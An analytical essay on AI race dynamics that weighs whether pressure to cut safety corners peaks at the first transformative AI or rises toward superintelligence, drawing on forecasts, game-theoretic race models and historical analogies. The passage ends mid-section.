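# Does the AI race peak at the first transformative AI or on the way to superintelligence?

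## The two stages and the two views

An AI race is a competition between companies or states to build advanced artificial intelligence before their rivals do. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic compete for customers and researchers, while the governments of the United States and China compete for economic and military power. Racing is risky in this field because a developer needs time to test a new system, study how it behaves and fix its faults before anyone can trust it, and a competitor who skips part of this work finishes sooner.

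Much of the literature discusses a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes as AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. The paper traces the race to the belief that the first country to reach AGI could dominate the others. This belief can start a race whether or not it is true. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) counts an actor as racing when the wish to arrive before others mainly drives its decisions about AI. Such an actor avoids rules and self-restraint that would slow its own work, and it tries to slow everybody else's.

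Writers who agree that competition reduces safety can still disagree about when it does the most damage. One view, here called the first-peak view, is that the temptation to cut corners is strongest as someone first reaches transformative AI. The other, the rising-pressure view, is that this temptation keeps growing after that point, while AI speeds up its own development and superintelligence comes within reach.

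### Four terms

In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. It described three routes to such a change. AI could do all the work of human scientists in developing another transformative technology. It could do, at roughly the cost of human labour, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages. Or it could change the world directly, as a weapon or a surveillance tool.

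Muehlhauser says in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that most readers set the bar too low. His chart of six measures of human power and well-being across recorded history shows a far larger change after the industrial revolution than after the Black Death or the two world wars. Software that took over most of the world's paid work would meet that bar, unlike a chatbot that made accountants a tenth faster. The bar is also vague. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which compares several definitions, calls it "far from obvious" what a change comparable to the industrial revolution would mean.

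AI-accelerated development is the period in which AI does much of the research that produces better AI. Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and Will MacAskill, in Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), divide the process into feedback loops. In the software loop, AI finds better training methods, which produce a better AI that can find still better methods. Each round takes about three months, the time needed to train a new leading model. AI can also design better chips, which takes many months to pay off, or help build more chip factories, which takes years. Progress keeps accelerating only if doubling research effort more than doubles the result, so that each doubling comes sooner than the last. The paper estimates a chance of about 50% that software alone meets this condition.

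*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (Forethought, 2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, illustrates what such a period might feel like by compressing the century from 1925 to 2025 into ten years. Technology speeds up, but the people who must decide what to do with it think no faster than before. The first nonstop flight across the Pacific takes place in late 1925 and the first moon landing in mid-1929. About 200 days separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first atomic test, and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours.

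A mild form of the acceleration is already under way. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. In November, the independent evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated from METR's figures that AI accounted for a speed-up of about 1.7 times.

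Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. This usual definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, adds a rough measure, by which a superintelligence surpasses the best person in a profession by twice as much as that person surpasses an ordinary professional, in fields as different as law, chemistry and military planning. *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay series *Situational Awareness*, describes billions of automated scientists and engineers, each much smarter than the smartest human, working day and night.

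A decisive strategic advantage, also Bostrom's term, is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. Aschenbrenner illustrates this with the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with military technology some 20 to 30 years ahead destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 dead and the Iraqis between 20,000 and 50,000. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could open a similar gap, even against a nuclear power. The comparison makes his thesis look somewhat stronger than it is, since Iraq was a single opponent without nuclear weapons, and a decisive strategic advantage has to hold against every rival at once. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligence. But belief in such an advantage matters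 as much to the study of racing as whether the advantage is real.

### The forecasters' milestones

The AI Futures Project sets several milestones between today's systems and superintelligence. It defines the early ones by what an AI company would rather give up, which avoids arguments about test scores.

| Milestone | What the AI can do | How to recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | All the programming in an AI company | The company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
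| Superhuman AI researcher | All the research in an AI company | The company would rather rely on AI alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | Virtually every cognitive task, at least as well as the top human experts | It can automate nearly all white-collar work |

The superhuman AI researcher differs from the Automated Coder in research taste, the AI Futures Project's term for skill at choosing which experiments to run and learning the right things from them. Once AI has this skill, human researchers no longer set the pace, and AI-accelerated development is fully under way.

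The forecast dates for these milestones have moved a great deal. The December 2025 model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. By the time of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's most bullish forecaster, had moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues all expected the superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and gave top-expert-dominating AI a 35 to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Both forecasts assume no large deliberate slowdown. Less than three months before making them, even the group's most aggressive forecast had given a less than 4% chance to the speed-up that METR then reported.

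The order of the milestones is a better basis for an argument about racing than their dates, which shift so much. In these forecasts, AI takes over AI research before it can do everyone else's desk work, so the second stage may be well under way before the first has reached most of the economy.

### A moment or a period

Forethought's *The First Type of Transformative AI?* (2025) argues that different types of transformative AI could arrive years apart, rather than as a single system with a launch date. AI could transform the economy, scientific research, warfare, or the way people find information and reach decisions. Whichever transformation comes first changes who holds power and what tools they have when the next one arrives. The essay sketches three possible paths, and the dispute over racing looks different on each.

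On the path that Forethought calls a silent intelligence explosion, AI has modest effects on the world until a breakthrough sets off rapid self-improvement. Superintelligence then arrives while institutions still look much like today's. The two stages nearly coincide because AI research is the first thing that AI transforms, so the first-peak and rising-pressure views would be hard to tell apart.

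On the "turbocharged economy" path, AI agents take on larger and larger tasks and growth picks up across many industries. Fortunes grow, large numbers of people lose their jobs, and governments struggle to keep up. The intelligence explosion begins in earnest only later. The two stages might be years apart, and the two views would lead to opposite predictions about those years.

In Forethought's remaining path, "epistemics first", AI becomes part of the systems people use to learn, deliberate and make deals well before it acts autonomously on a large scale. Competitors would then enter the later stage with a clearer understanding of each other's position and better ways to strike a bargain, which should ease the pressure to race. But that pressure could just as well increase if AI misleads the people who depend on it.

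Forethought thinks that the silent path gets more attention than it deserves, because technology seldom advances in large jumps and the AI of 2025 already seemed close to the kind that could change whole sectors. The events of 2026 support this only in part. AI has sped up AI research before producing anything like an industrial revolution elsewhere, which looks like the research-first order that Forethought played down. But this has not happened silently, since chief executives have written public essays about it and outside evaluators have measured it.

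"The first transformative AI" is best read as a period whose boundaries differ between competitors. A software company may see the finish line in the market for office work, while a defence ministry may see it in cyberwarfare or the hunt for submarines. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum allow for such differences. They count any AI powerful enough to confer a decisive strategic advantage as a possible target of a race, which may begin long before such a system is near and continue after it exists. The race may therefore have more than one peak, and the peaks may come at different times for different competitors.

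### The two views at their strongest

The first-peak view holds that the pressure to skip safety tests is greatest just before someone builds the first transformative AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that AI development increasingly resembles a winner-take-all contest, in which the first to reach key capabilities collects an outsized share of the rewards. Just before that point, several contenders are close enough to win and none can be sure of it, so a company or country that delays by a month might lose everything. On this view, the pressure eases afterwards. The leader has a position to protect and can act with some caution, while the followers gain little by hurrying towards second place. Governments and the public have also seen what the technology does and have reason to regulate it.

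Proponents of the rising-pressure view reply that crossing the threshold does not end the race, because the larger prize lies beyond it. In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, Aschenbrenner compares the two stages to the atomic bomb and the far more destructive hydrogen bomb that followed seven years later. Once AI does the research, each month brings more progress than before, and a follower a few months behind may face a far more capable system. Both sides know this, and each knows that the other does. *The Free World Must Prevail* concludes that with a lead of only two months the United States would have "no margin at all for safety" and would almost certainly race through its own intelligence explosion. An arms-control treaty would be extremely unstable, since a party that broke it could reach superintelligence before the others had time to respond. On this view, the pressure grows as progress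 speeds up, and eases only once someone has won or everyone has lost control.

### Pressure, danger and the state of safety work

Arguments about AI races often conflate the pressure to hurry, the danger of the systems and the adequacy of the safety measures. All three change over time, and they may not all be at their worst at once.

Competitive pressure can be high while danger is low. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, Google rushed to catch up, but Amodei points out that the models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents in the world or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. Conversely, a single developer with no rivals could build a superintelligence that nobody knows how to control, which would be extremely dangerous even without a race.

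The adequacy of safety measures depends on the gap between what a system requires and what its developers have. That gap depends on how much research they have done as well as on how powerful the system is. Amodei believes that an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown. They disagree about how much safety work is needed, and either could be right whether the pressure is rising or falling.

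Amodei's description of the present as the "most treacherous stretch of the journey", in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), needs the same care. It is about danger, so it would be weak evidence that competitors feel more tempted to cut corners now than they did before or will later. The first-peak and rising-pressure views disagree only about temptation, meaning how much extra risk of disaster a competitor will accept to arrive one month sooner. The need for safety effort may peak at a different point than temptation does.

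### What turns on the answer

Two kinds of preparation depend on when the race peaks: agreements between rivals to hold back, and safety reserves, meaning time, money or computing power that a developer can use for safety when it has to. The most important reserve is a lead over competitors. Aschenbrenner imagines "cashing in" part of that lead by, say, delaying for six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion.

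If the pressure peaks at the first transformative AI, agreements and reserves must be in place before that stage. Anything still missing afterwards will be easier to add, because competitors will be calmer and better AI tools can help. A leader should also use its reserve early, because restraint is hardest then.

If the pressure to race keeps rising after transformative AI arrives, an early agreement will become harder to keep. Surviving that arrival would be weak evidence that a treaty would last, because the reward for breaking it would still be growing. A leader that had used up its lead by then would have none left for the months that mattered most. Rivals also couldn't count on being able to write new rules at that point. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that some measures are feasible only before the intelligence explosion, including agreements to share power after AGI and the reform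 of slow institutions.

On either view, acting early means acting with less knowledge. Amodei thought that the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because researchers could not have done much with the extra time, whereas current models give them a great deal to study. Waiting therefore leads to better-informed safety rules, but it also makes them harder to agree on if race pressure is rising.

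## What race intensity is and how to measure it

Race intensity is the extra risk of disaster that a competitor will accept to gain a month. This is what the first-peak and rising-pressure views disagree about. Nobody can observe this willingness directly, so people tend to judge a race by how much the competitors spend, how fast they progress, how many there are and how they talk about each other. Any of these can make the race look more intense even as the competitors become less willing to take risks.

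### Money, speed, numbers and talk

A developer can spend extra money on safety as well as on speed. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* models firms that divide scarce resources between the two. In this model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI closer but can make the outcome safer or more dangerous. According to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, extra resources may improve safety when there are few competitors, because each then has enough to work on both speed and safety.

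Fast progress is also a poor measure of race intensity. If a new chip let every developer train its models in half the time, they would all progress faster but none would gain on the others, so none would have a new reason to skip a safety test. A leader might even use some of the time it saved for more testing. Amodei made his call to pace frontier AI development just as progress was speeding up. Calling for restraint is easier than practising it, but fast progress can evidently make a competitor more afraid of disaster as well as more eager to win.

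Adding competitors can raise or lower the pressure on each company to race. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Gan (2026) models companies that compete for a commercial prize and share the risk of a catastrophe. In the main version, the companies split a fixed total of danger among them, and each races harder as the field grows. If each company instead adds a fixed amount of danger, the pressure on any one of them peaks at three companies and eases slightly when a fourth and a fifth join, because each has a smaller chance of the prize and a month's head start improves that chance by less. The total danger still rises, since more companies could cause the catastrophe.

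Hostile talk can be a misleading measure of how intense a race is. In October 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". Soviet leaders hoped the Americans would think themselves too far behind to compete, according to *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023). By 1961 the Soviet Union had four intercontinental missiles and the United States had 40. The boast was a poor guide to Soviet effort, though it frightened the Americans into a rapid build-up. Threats can also grow louder as a country falls too far behind to take risks. In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a follower with little capability does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

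### A simple measure

Imagine a developer that is deciding whether to skip a month of safety testing. Skipping it raises the developer's chance of winning the race by Δp. If V is the difference in value between winning and losing, the month saved is worth Δp × V. Skipping the tests also adds a risk r of a disaster in which the developer itself would lose L, so the expected cost is r × L. The developer breaks even when r × L = Δp × V, which gives the largest extra risk it will accept:

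r = Δp × V / L

The formula slightly overstates this risk, because a better chance of winning is worth nothing if the disaster happens, but the difference is negligible for risks of a few percent. V and L can be in any unit, such as dollars or a measure of national power, as long as both use the same one.

The figures in this table are invented.

| Case | Δp | V | L | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.02 | 100 | 200 | 1% |
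| Stakes ten times larger, a month counts for more | 0.05 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2.5% |
| Stakes ten times larger, a month counts for less | 0.005 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.25% |

Making V and L ten times larger does not alone change r. The difference between the cases comes entirely from Δp, the added chance of winning from one month of speed. The rising-pressure view therefore can't rest only on the claim that superintelligence is a bigger prize than the first transformative AI. A bigger prize makes the race more intense only if the potential loss grows more slowly than the prize, or if each month of speed adds more to the chance of winning.

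The potential loss, L, may well grow more slowly than V, because a company can lose no more than it has, however much damage its system does to others. If V rose to 1,000 while L stayed at 200, a developer with a Δp of 0.02 would accept a risk of 10 percent for a single month. L could also grow faster than V, since a company or country that has already grown rich from AI has more to lose in a disaster.

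Small monthly risks also add up. A racer that accepts a 1 percent risk for each month it cuts from its schedule accepts a total risk of about 11 percent if it cuts a year. Rendall and colleagues think officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. Officials could reach that level without accepting an extreme risk for any single month.

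Gan's model gives an idea of how large r could be. For three evenly matched companies, a month's head start raises the chance of winning the prize by about 1.7 percentage points, and the prize is worth one and a half times what each company would lose in a catastrophe. Because of competition, each company therefore accepts about 2.5 percent of extra risk to move a month faster. Impatience adds another 0.25 percent, because profits are worth less the later they come. When all three companies hurry by a month, the risk to the whole industry rises by about 8.3 percent. If a common rule held them all to the same pace, none could get ahead by hurrying, and together they would accept only 0.25 percent of extra risk to move a month faster.

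These numbers do not describe any actual company. Gan set the strength of competition to make the model's companies race at an assumed pace, and assumed a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at that pace. If that chance is 25 percent instead, the industry's figure falls from 8.3 to 1.7 percent. The comparison between racing and a common rule still holds, but the size of r is very uncertain.

### When a rival would cause the disaster anyway

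The measure counts only the risk that a racer adds by hurrying. If a rival will take the same risk anyway, holding back may not make the racer much safer.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, weigh the same quantities for two states deciding whether to pause work on superintelligence. Pausing lowers a state's chance of winning but also reduces the risk of disaster. In one of their cases, the states are equally capable, luck plays a small part, the winner takes everything and racing carries a 15 percent risk of disaster. Their formulas then imply that a state will pause alongside a pausing rival if losing control would be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good. If the rival keeps racing, losing control has to be about 8.9 times as bad, because a state that pauses alone will probably lose the race and remains exposed to whatever the winner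 builds.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, takes this reasoning to its limit. If a disaster would hit both sides equally, and would be just as likely whichever of them deployed its AI first, its size doesn't affect the decision, so a racer has nothing to gain from caution. Tan uses "suicide region" for the range of situations in which it is rational for each side to deploy AI even though the expected result is worse than not deploying it.

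The conclusion depends on each side being sure that the other will go ahead and that its own system would be no safer than its rival's. A developer that could build a safer system, or whose restraint might persuade the rival to slow down, still has reason to care about L. Tan's argument fits the last weeks of a race better than its early years, when competitors can still influence each other's plans.

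Measuring r for real people is harder than deriving it. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a game in which participants chose between safe and unsafe development over at least five rounds, while the experimenters varied the maximum risk of unsafe development. These choices show how much risk people will take for speed. But players in the game risked only their own outcomes, whereas a disaster in an AI race would also harm people who had no part in the choice. For companies and governments, the best available evidence is how they trade speed against safety. A company that delays a product by a month to remove a small risk has a low r, even if its executives say they want to win.

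### Responsible development under competition

L includes only what the racer would lose, which may be far less than the harm to everybody else. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) examines why this loss may be too small to keep a company careful. It defines development as responsible if it keeps the risk of harm at a level most people would find tolerable. This requires testing a system, studying its likely social effects and being willing to delay or abandon it.

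In most industries, three pressures raise L: customers avoid products they know to be unsafe, courts award damages, and regulators impose fines. Askell and colleagues think these pressures are weaker in AI. Customers cannot judge the safety of a complex model, and even its developer may be overconfident. Much of the harm may fall on people who never bought the product, and a large enough disaster would cost more than the company or its insurer could pay. National regulation is also difficult when companies can move abroad.

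Being first to market is valuable in the drug industry too, yet drug companies do not generally race each other to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason is that regulation, liability and the market make these companies bear more of the cost of their failures. A drug company can therefore be in a great hurry and still have a low r.

Where such pressures are weak, one company may cut its safety work to move up in the race. This worsens its rivals' prospects, so they cut their safety work too. The companies end up in much the same positions as if they had all stayed careful, but their systems are more dangerous, and the prize may be barely worth winning.

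A company's choice also depends on what it expects its rival to do. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a company values the outcome at 10 if both companies are careful, 8 if it alone cuts corners, 4 if both cut corners, and 0 if it alone is careful. Being careful is then the better choice only if the company thinks its rival is more than 67 percent likely to be careful too. If cutting corners alone were worth 5 instead of 8, a 45 percent chance would be enough. Askell and colleagues list a smaller advantage from cutting corners alone as one of five things that help companies cooperate. The others are more trust, larger gains when everyone is careful, smaller losses for a company that is careful alone, and larger losses when nobody is careful.

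Companies that cooperate on safety can still compete in research. American nuclear power companies, for example, have an industry body that inspects their plants and spreads good practice. Askell and colleagues report that people generally consider it more successful than a similar programme in the chemical industry, perhaps because a government regulator oversees it and can impose real penalties.

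Winning may also be worth less than talk of a race suggests. Askell and colleagues point out that latecomers can often benefit from the leader's research and learn from what happened in its market. An essay in Lawfare argues that knowledge leaks so easily in AI that the leader's acceleration often helps its competitors catch up. If a lead soon disappears, it makes little sense to risk a disaster to gain it.

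### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a model of AI racing that many later papers have used or extended. Several teams compete to build the first AI, which the model assumes will be very powerful. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, so the losing teams' safety levels don't affect the danger.

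A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team does not care who wins, and at 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) interprets an enmity of 0.4 to mean that a team regards a rival's victory as 40 percent as bad as a disaster.

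The maximum μ determines how much capability matters relative to safety. If μ is 0.1, a team can overtake any rival by lowering its safety level by 0.1. If μ is 4, capabilities differ so widely that a weak team may lose even if it takes no precautions.

When every team knows all the capabilities, the leader's safety depends on its capability gap over the second team, Δ. Suppose the leader chooses a safety level s. To overtake it, the second team has to make up the gap by lowering its own safety to just under s − Δ. Its AI would then succeed with a probability of about s − Δ, which is also what overtaking is worth to it. If it lets the leader win, it gets 1 − e whenever the leader's AI succeeds, or (1 − e) × s on average. The second team is indifferent between the two when

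s − Δ = (1 − e) × s

which simplifies to e × s = Δ. The leader's safety level is therefore

s = Δ / e

with a maximum of 1. If the leader were more careful than this, the second team would gain by overtaking it. Being less careful would only endanger a victory that the leader already has. Emery-Xu and colleagues also give the second team's safety level, which is (1 − e) × Δ / e as long as the gap is smaller than the enmity. This makes the two scores exactly level, so the leader cannot relax.

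With a gap of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, which means a 40 percent risk of disaster. If enmity rises to 1, safety falls to 0.3 and the risk rises to 70 percent. If enmity stays at 0.5 but the gap widens to 0.5, the leader chooses complete safety.

Bova and colleagues use the model to study what happens if every company promises to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. Losing is then less bad for a company, because the winner keeps less and the loser values some of what the donations pay for. If companies pledged half the prize to causes they valued as much as their own profits, the effective enmity would halve. In the example with a gap of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level would double to 0.6. The promise works by reducing V, and it depends on the winner keeping its word after becoming extremely powerful.

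### More teams, more knowledge

Armstrong and colleagues also consider the case where no team knows any capability, even its own. All n teams then choose the same safety level s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount x, its chance of winning rises by x/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so it gains s × e × x/μ. The extra risk of disaster only matters if the team would have won anyway, so it comes to x/n. The gain equals the added risk when s = μ / (e × n), again up to a maximum of 1. This is the same calculation as r = Δp × V / L, with L equal to 1.

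The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give the following risks of disaster when enmity is at its maximum of 1.

| Teams | μ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everybody knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 4 | 20% | 33% | 45% |

The danger falls as capability counts for more, because cutting corners then gives less of an advantage. Going from two teams to five makes every case in the table more dangerous, but it can lower the danger when each team knows only its own capability. With an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 5, for example, the risk falls from 3 to 1.3 percent. Only weak teams take risks in that situation, and a weak team seldom wins against four others. The race is no less intense, because a team with a given level of capability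 is no more careful than before.

The most surprising result is that knowing more about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows nothing about its position cannot tell whether cutting corners would help it win or ruin a race it would have won anyway. When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take more risks. When all capabilities are public, even a very capable leader takes risks if the second team is close behind. At lower levels of enmity, however, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge.

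In the model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck through a number they call decisiveness, which measures how strongly a small lead affects the chance of winning. When decisiveness is low, a team gains little by cutting corners, because its rival may win by chance anyway. Public knowledge is then safer than private knowledge, since teams that learn they are far apart compete less. Public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when a small lead is likely to decide the race.

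Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the effect of public knowledge with the space race. President Eisenhower had given the American satellite programme low priority until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik 1 in October 1957. The United States hurried to catch up, failed with one satellite in December and succeeded in January. The case fits the prediction that news of a close rival makes a country hurry. It is much weaker evidence about intensity as defined here, because a failed satellite launch was an embarrassment, not a global disaster.

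### One finish line, one decision

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, each team chooses its safety level once, and the race ends when a team builds an AI. Askell and colleagues point out that AI development may instead be a perpetual race, in which companies keep trying to stay ahead. The model of Roussel and colleagues also ends at the first success, which they list as a limitation because the loser might carry on and build a superintelligence of its own.

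We can apply the model once to the first transformative AI and once to superintelligence. If enmity doubled between the two stages and the gap stayed the same, the leader's safety would halve, as the rising-pressure view predicts. If the gap also doubled, safety would stay the same, and if it more than doubled, the leader could be more careful than before, as the first-peak view predicts. We can't use the model to determine which of these is more likely, because we have to supply the values for the gap and the enmity ourselves.

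It also does not connect the stages, so a team cannot save part of its lead for a more dangerous period, use AI from the first stage to make the second one safer, or slow down after a near-accident. In models of races with several stages, the gap can change along the way. In models such as the one in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), where two firms choose their speed at every moment, the shared danger can change over time.

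## The case for a peak at the first transformative AI

The argument for an early peak has four premises:

1. The first competitor to build transformative AI wins a large prize in revenue, talent, computing power, influence over standards and military strength.
2. Several rivals are close together at that point, so a month's delay could change who wins.
3. Nobody knows how long the winner's advantage will last, so each competitor plans for the worst.
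4. The pressure eases afterwards, because the followers give up or catch up, or because rules and agreements arrive.

Writers on AI races accept each of these claims at least in part, but nobody seems to defend the whole argument. Some formal models assume its conclusion. Tan, for example, models a race to AGI in which the first to arrive gains decisive dominance and the second loses its sovereignty. The pressure in such a model has to peak at AGI, because the model doesn't cover anything after that.

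The timing of the peak depends on where the race is assumed to end. Gan ends it at top-expert-dominating AI, which three racing companies reach 18 months after AI has automated programming. Gan assumes that three-quarters of the danger falls in the last three of those months and that the danger then ends. But each company in the model chooses one level of research effort for the whole period, so the model can't show whether companies become more or less willing to take risks during it.

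### What the winner gets

According to *The AI Risk Spectrum*, the first to reach key capabilities gains market share, the best talent and data, and the ability to set industry standards. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes markets in which one company captures a very large share even if customers only slightly prefer its product. A developer that could take the lead in such a market by skipping some tests has a strong incentive to skip them.

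Being first has brought OpenAI large revenue so far, but it has not kept the company ahead. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and by August 2025 its annualized revenue had reached $13 billion. Anthropic had begun that year at about $1 billion, according to You and Bye (2026) in *An update on AI's most important number*. PYMNTS reported in *Anthropic Beats OpenAI in Revenue for First Time* (2026) that Anthropic's revenue passed OpenAI's in the second quarter of 2026. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, put OpenAI's annualized revenue at $50 billion in October. A month later, Ehsan (2026) cited a company filing that put Anthropic's at $81 billion, in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run Rate*. The real gap is smaller because Anthropic counts sales through partners in full. Counted the same way, OpenAI's annualized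 revenue would be about $70 billion.

These figures show that the market is large, but they don't show that winning is worth much more than losing. That difference is V in the formula for race intensity, r = Δp × V / L. A company that falls to second place and still takes in $50 billion a year has lost far less than everything. Coming second could be worse in the market for transformative AI, which these figures don't cover, since neither company has yet changed the world as much as the industrial revolution did.

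Older technologies also suggest that leads fade, though not always quickly. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a study for the think tank RAND, collects some of the evidence. Economists usually assume that the knowledge a company gains from research loses about 15 percent of its value each year. A lead in AI that faded at that rate would halve in four to five years. Smartphones took about four years to spread from 10 to 50 percent of users. Such leads are temporary by historical standards, but they could easily outlast the 18 months that Gan's racing companies need to reach top-expert-dominating AI.

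Sytsma uses this evidence in a model of two economies, a leader and a follower. Better AI helps the leader use AI more widely, wider use teaches it how to improve the AI, and the extra income buys more computing hardware. Meanwhile, knowledge spreads to the follower. Sytsma gave the leader a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and ran the model 4,000 times with different settings. The follower eventually caught up in about 20 percent of runs, however long the head start. A longer head start mainly made the lasting gaps larger. Where investment responded quickly, the share of runs in which the leader became 100 times richer within 20 years rose from 46 percent with a 3-month head start to 62 percent with a 24-month one.

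These percentages depend on the ranges from which Sytsma drew the settings, so they are not forecasts. The most important setting is how strongly better AI directly speeds up the development of still better AI. Sytsma drew it evenly from a range that was five-eighths positive, so AI must have sped up its own development in about 2,500 of the runs. Nearly 80 percent of those runs ended in a 100-fold gap, compared with about 5 percent of the others. The model also assumes that nobody loses control of the AI. Under these assumptions, an early lead seldom turns into overwhelming dominance unless AI accelerates its own development, which happens in the later stage of the race.

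### Technologies that nobody won

In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, the blogger Scott Alexander responds to people who oppose slowing AI down because China might win the race. He doubts that most technologies have a winner, and considers the case where AI is no more important than electricity, cars or computers. Thomas Edison got rich from electricity, but his descendants do not rule the world, and the United States gained no special advantage. Karl Benz and Henry Ford got rich from cars, but Toyota and Tesla are now as important as the companies Benz and Ford founded. Steve Jobs and Bill Gates got rich from computers, but the centre of chip manufacturing is in Taiwan. Each technology developed in many small steps, the balance of power hardly changed, and all developed countries now have all three.

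Alexander argues that nuclear weapons were different because a country either has them or doesn't. When the United States invented stealth bombers, its enemies had slightly worse planes, but when it invented the atomic bomb, they had only ordinary bombs, since there is no slightly worse atomic bomb that destroys half a city. He thinks AI is more like the stealth bomber, because a country two years behind still has AI.

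Alexander allows one exception, which is that AI might cross a threshold beyond which it improves itself so fast that a six-month lead in the evening becomes a lead of centuries by the next morning. He is sceptical of this, because computing power often limits AI progress. If it happened, he thinks the winner would almost certainly lose control, having had no time to correct one version before a far more powerful one replaced it. He therefore accuses some opponents of a slowdown of inconsistency. Losing the race hardly matters if AI is an ordinary technology, and if losing would be a catastrophe, so would winning with an unsafe AI.

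Alexander's objection weakens the case for a peak at the first transformative AI more than the case for a later peak. An AI about as important as electricity or the computer is close to what "transformative AI" means, and he argues that nobody stays ahead in that kind of race for long. If there is a sharp threshold, it probably comes later, when AI improves itself.

His evidence that all developed countries have electricity, cars and computers is partly circular, since a country that failed to adopt them would not count as developed. A country afraid of falling behind may be thinking of the countries that never caught up.

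The first of two good replies to Alexander is that competitors act on the advantage they expect, even if the history of technology gives them little reason to expect it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that what matters about competition between AI companies is that their decision-makers seem to believe in a first-mover advantage. Governments may believe in one too. Lohn and Geist (2018), in *Will Artificial Intelligence Undermine Nuclear Stability?*, cite Vladimir Putin's declaration that the country that leads in AI will eventually rule the world. They think other powers hold similar views but express them less bluntly.

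Geist and Lohn's RAND paper (2018) on AI and nuclear war reports that some experts think AI only has to seem highly effective to be destabilising. If a country believed that a rival's AI could find its mobile missile launchers, it might build more missiles or strike first, even if that belief were wrong.

The second reply is that a temporary lead can be worth a great deal. Alexander himself says America's brief monopoly on atomic weapons was enough to win the Second World War. Stafford and colleagues say the prize in their model could be a lasting strategic advantage or a short-lived one important enough to start a race. For companies, an even smaller advantage can be reason enough to race. Alexander judges winners by whether the balance of power between countries changed, but Ford didn't need to change it to have a good reason to hurry.

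These replies explain why companies and governments would race towards transformative AI, but not why the race would peak there, because a government that overestimates the value of transformative AI may overestimate the value of superintelligence by even more.

### Close rivals and worst-case planning

AI companies are close enough to overtake one another, as happened between OpenAI and Anthropic. More competitors can add to the pressure. They do in the main version of Gan's model, and in a model that UChicago News describes, each company shifts resources from safety to speed as more companies enter.

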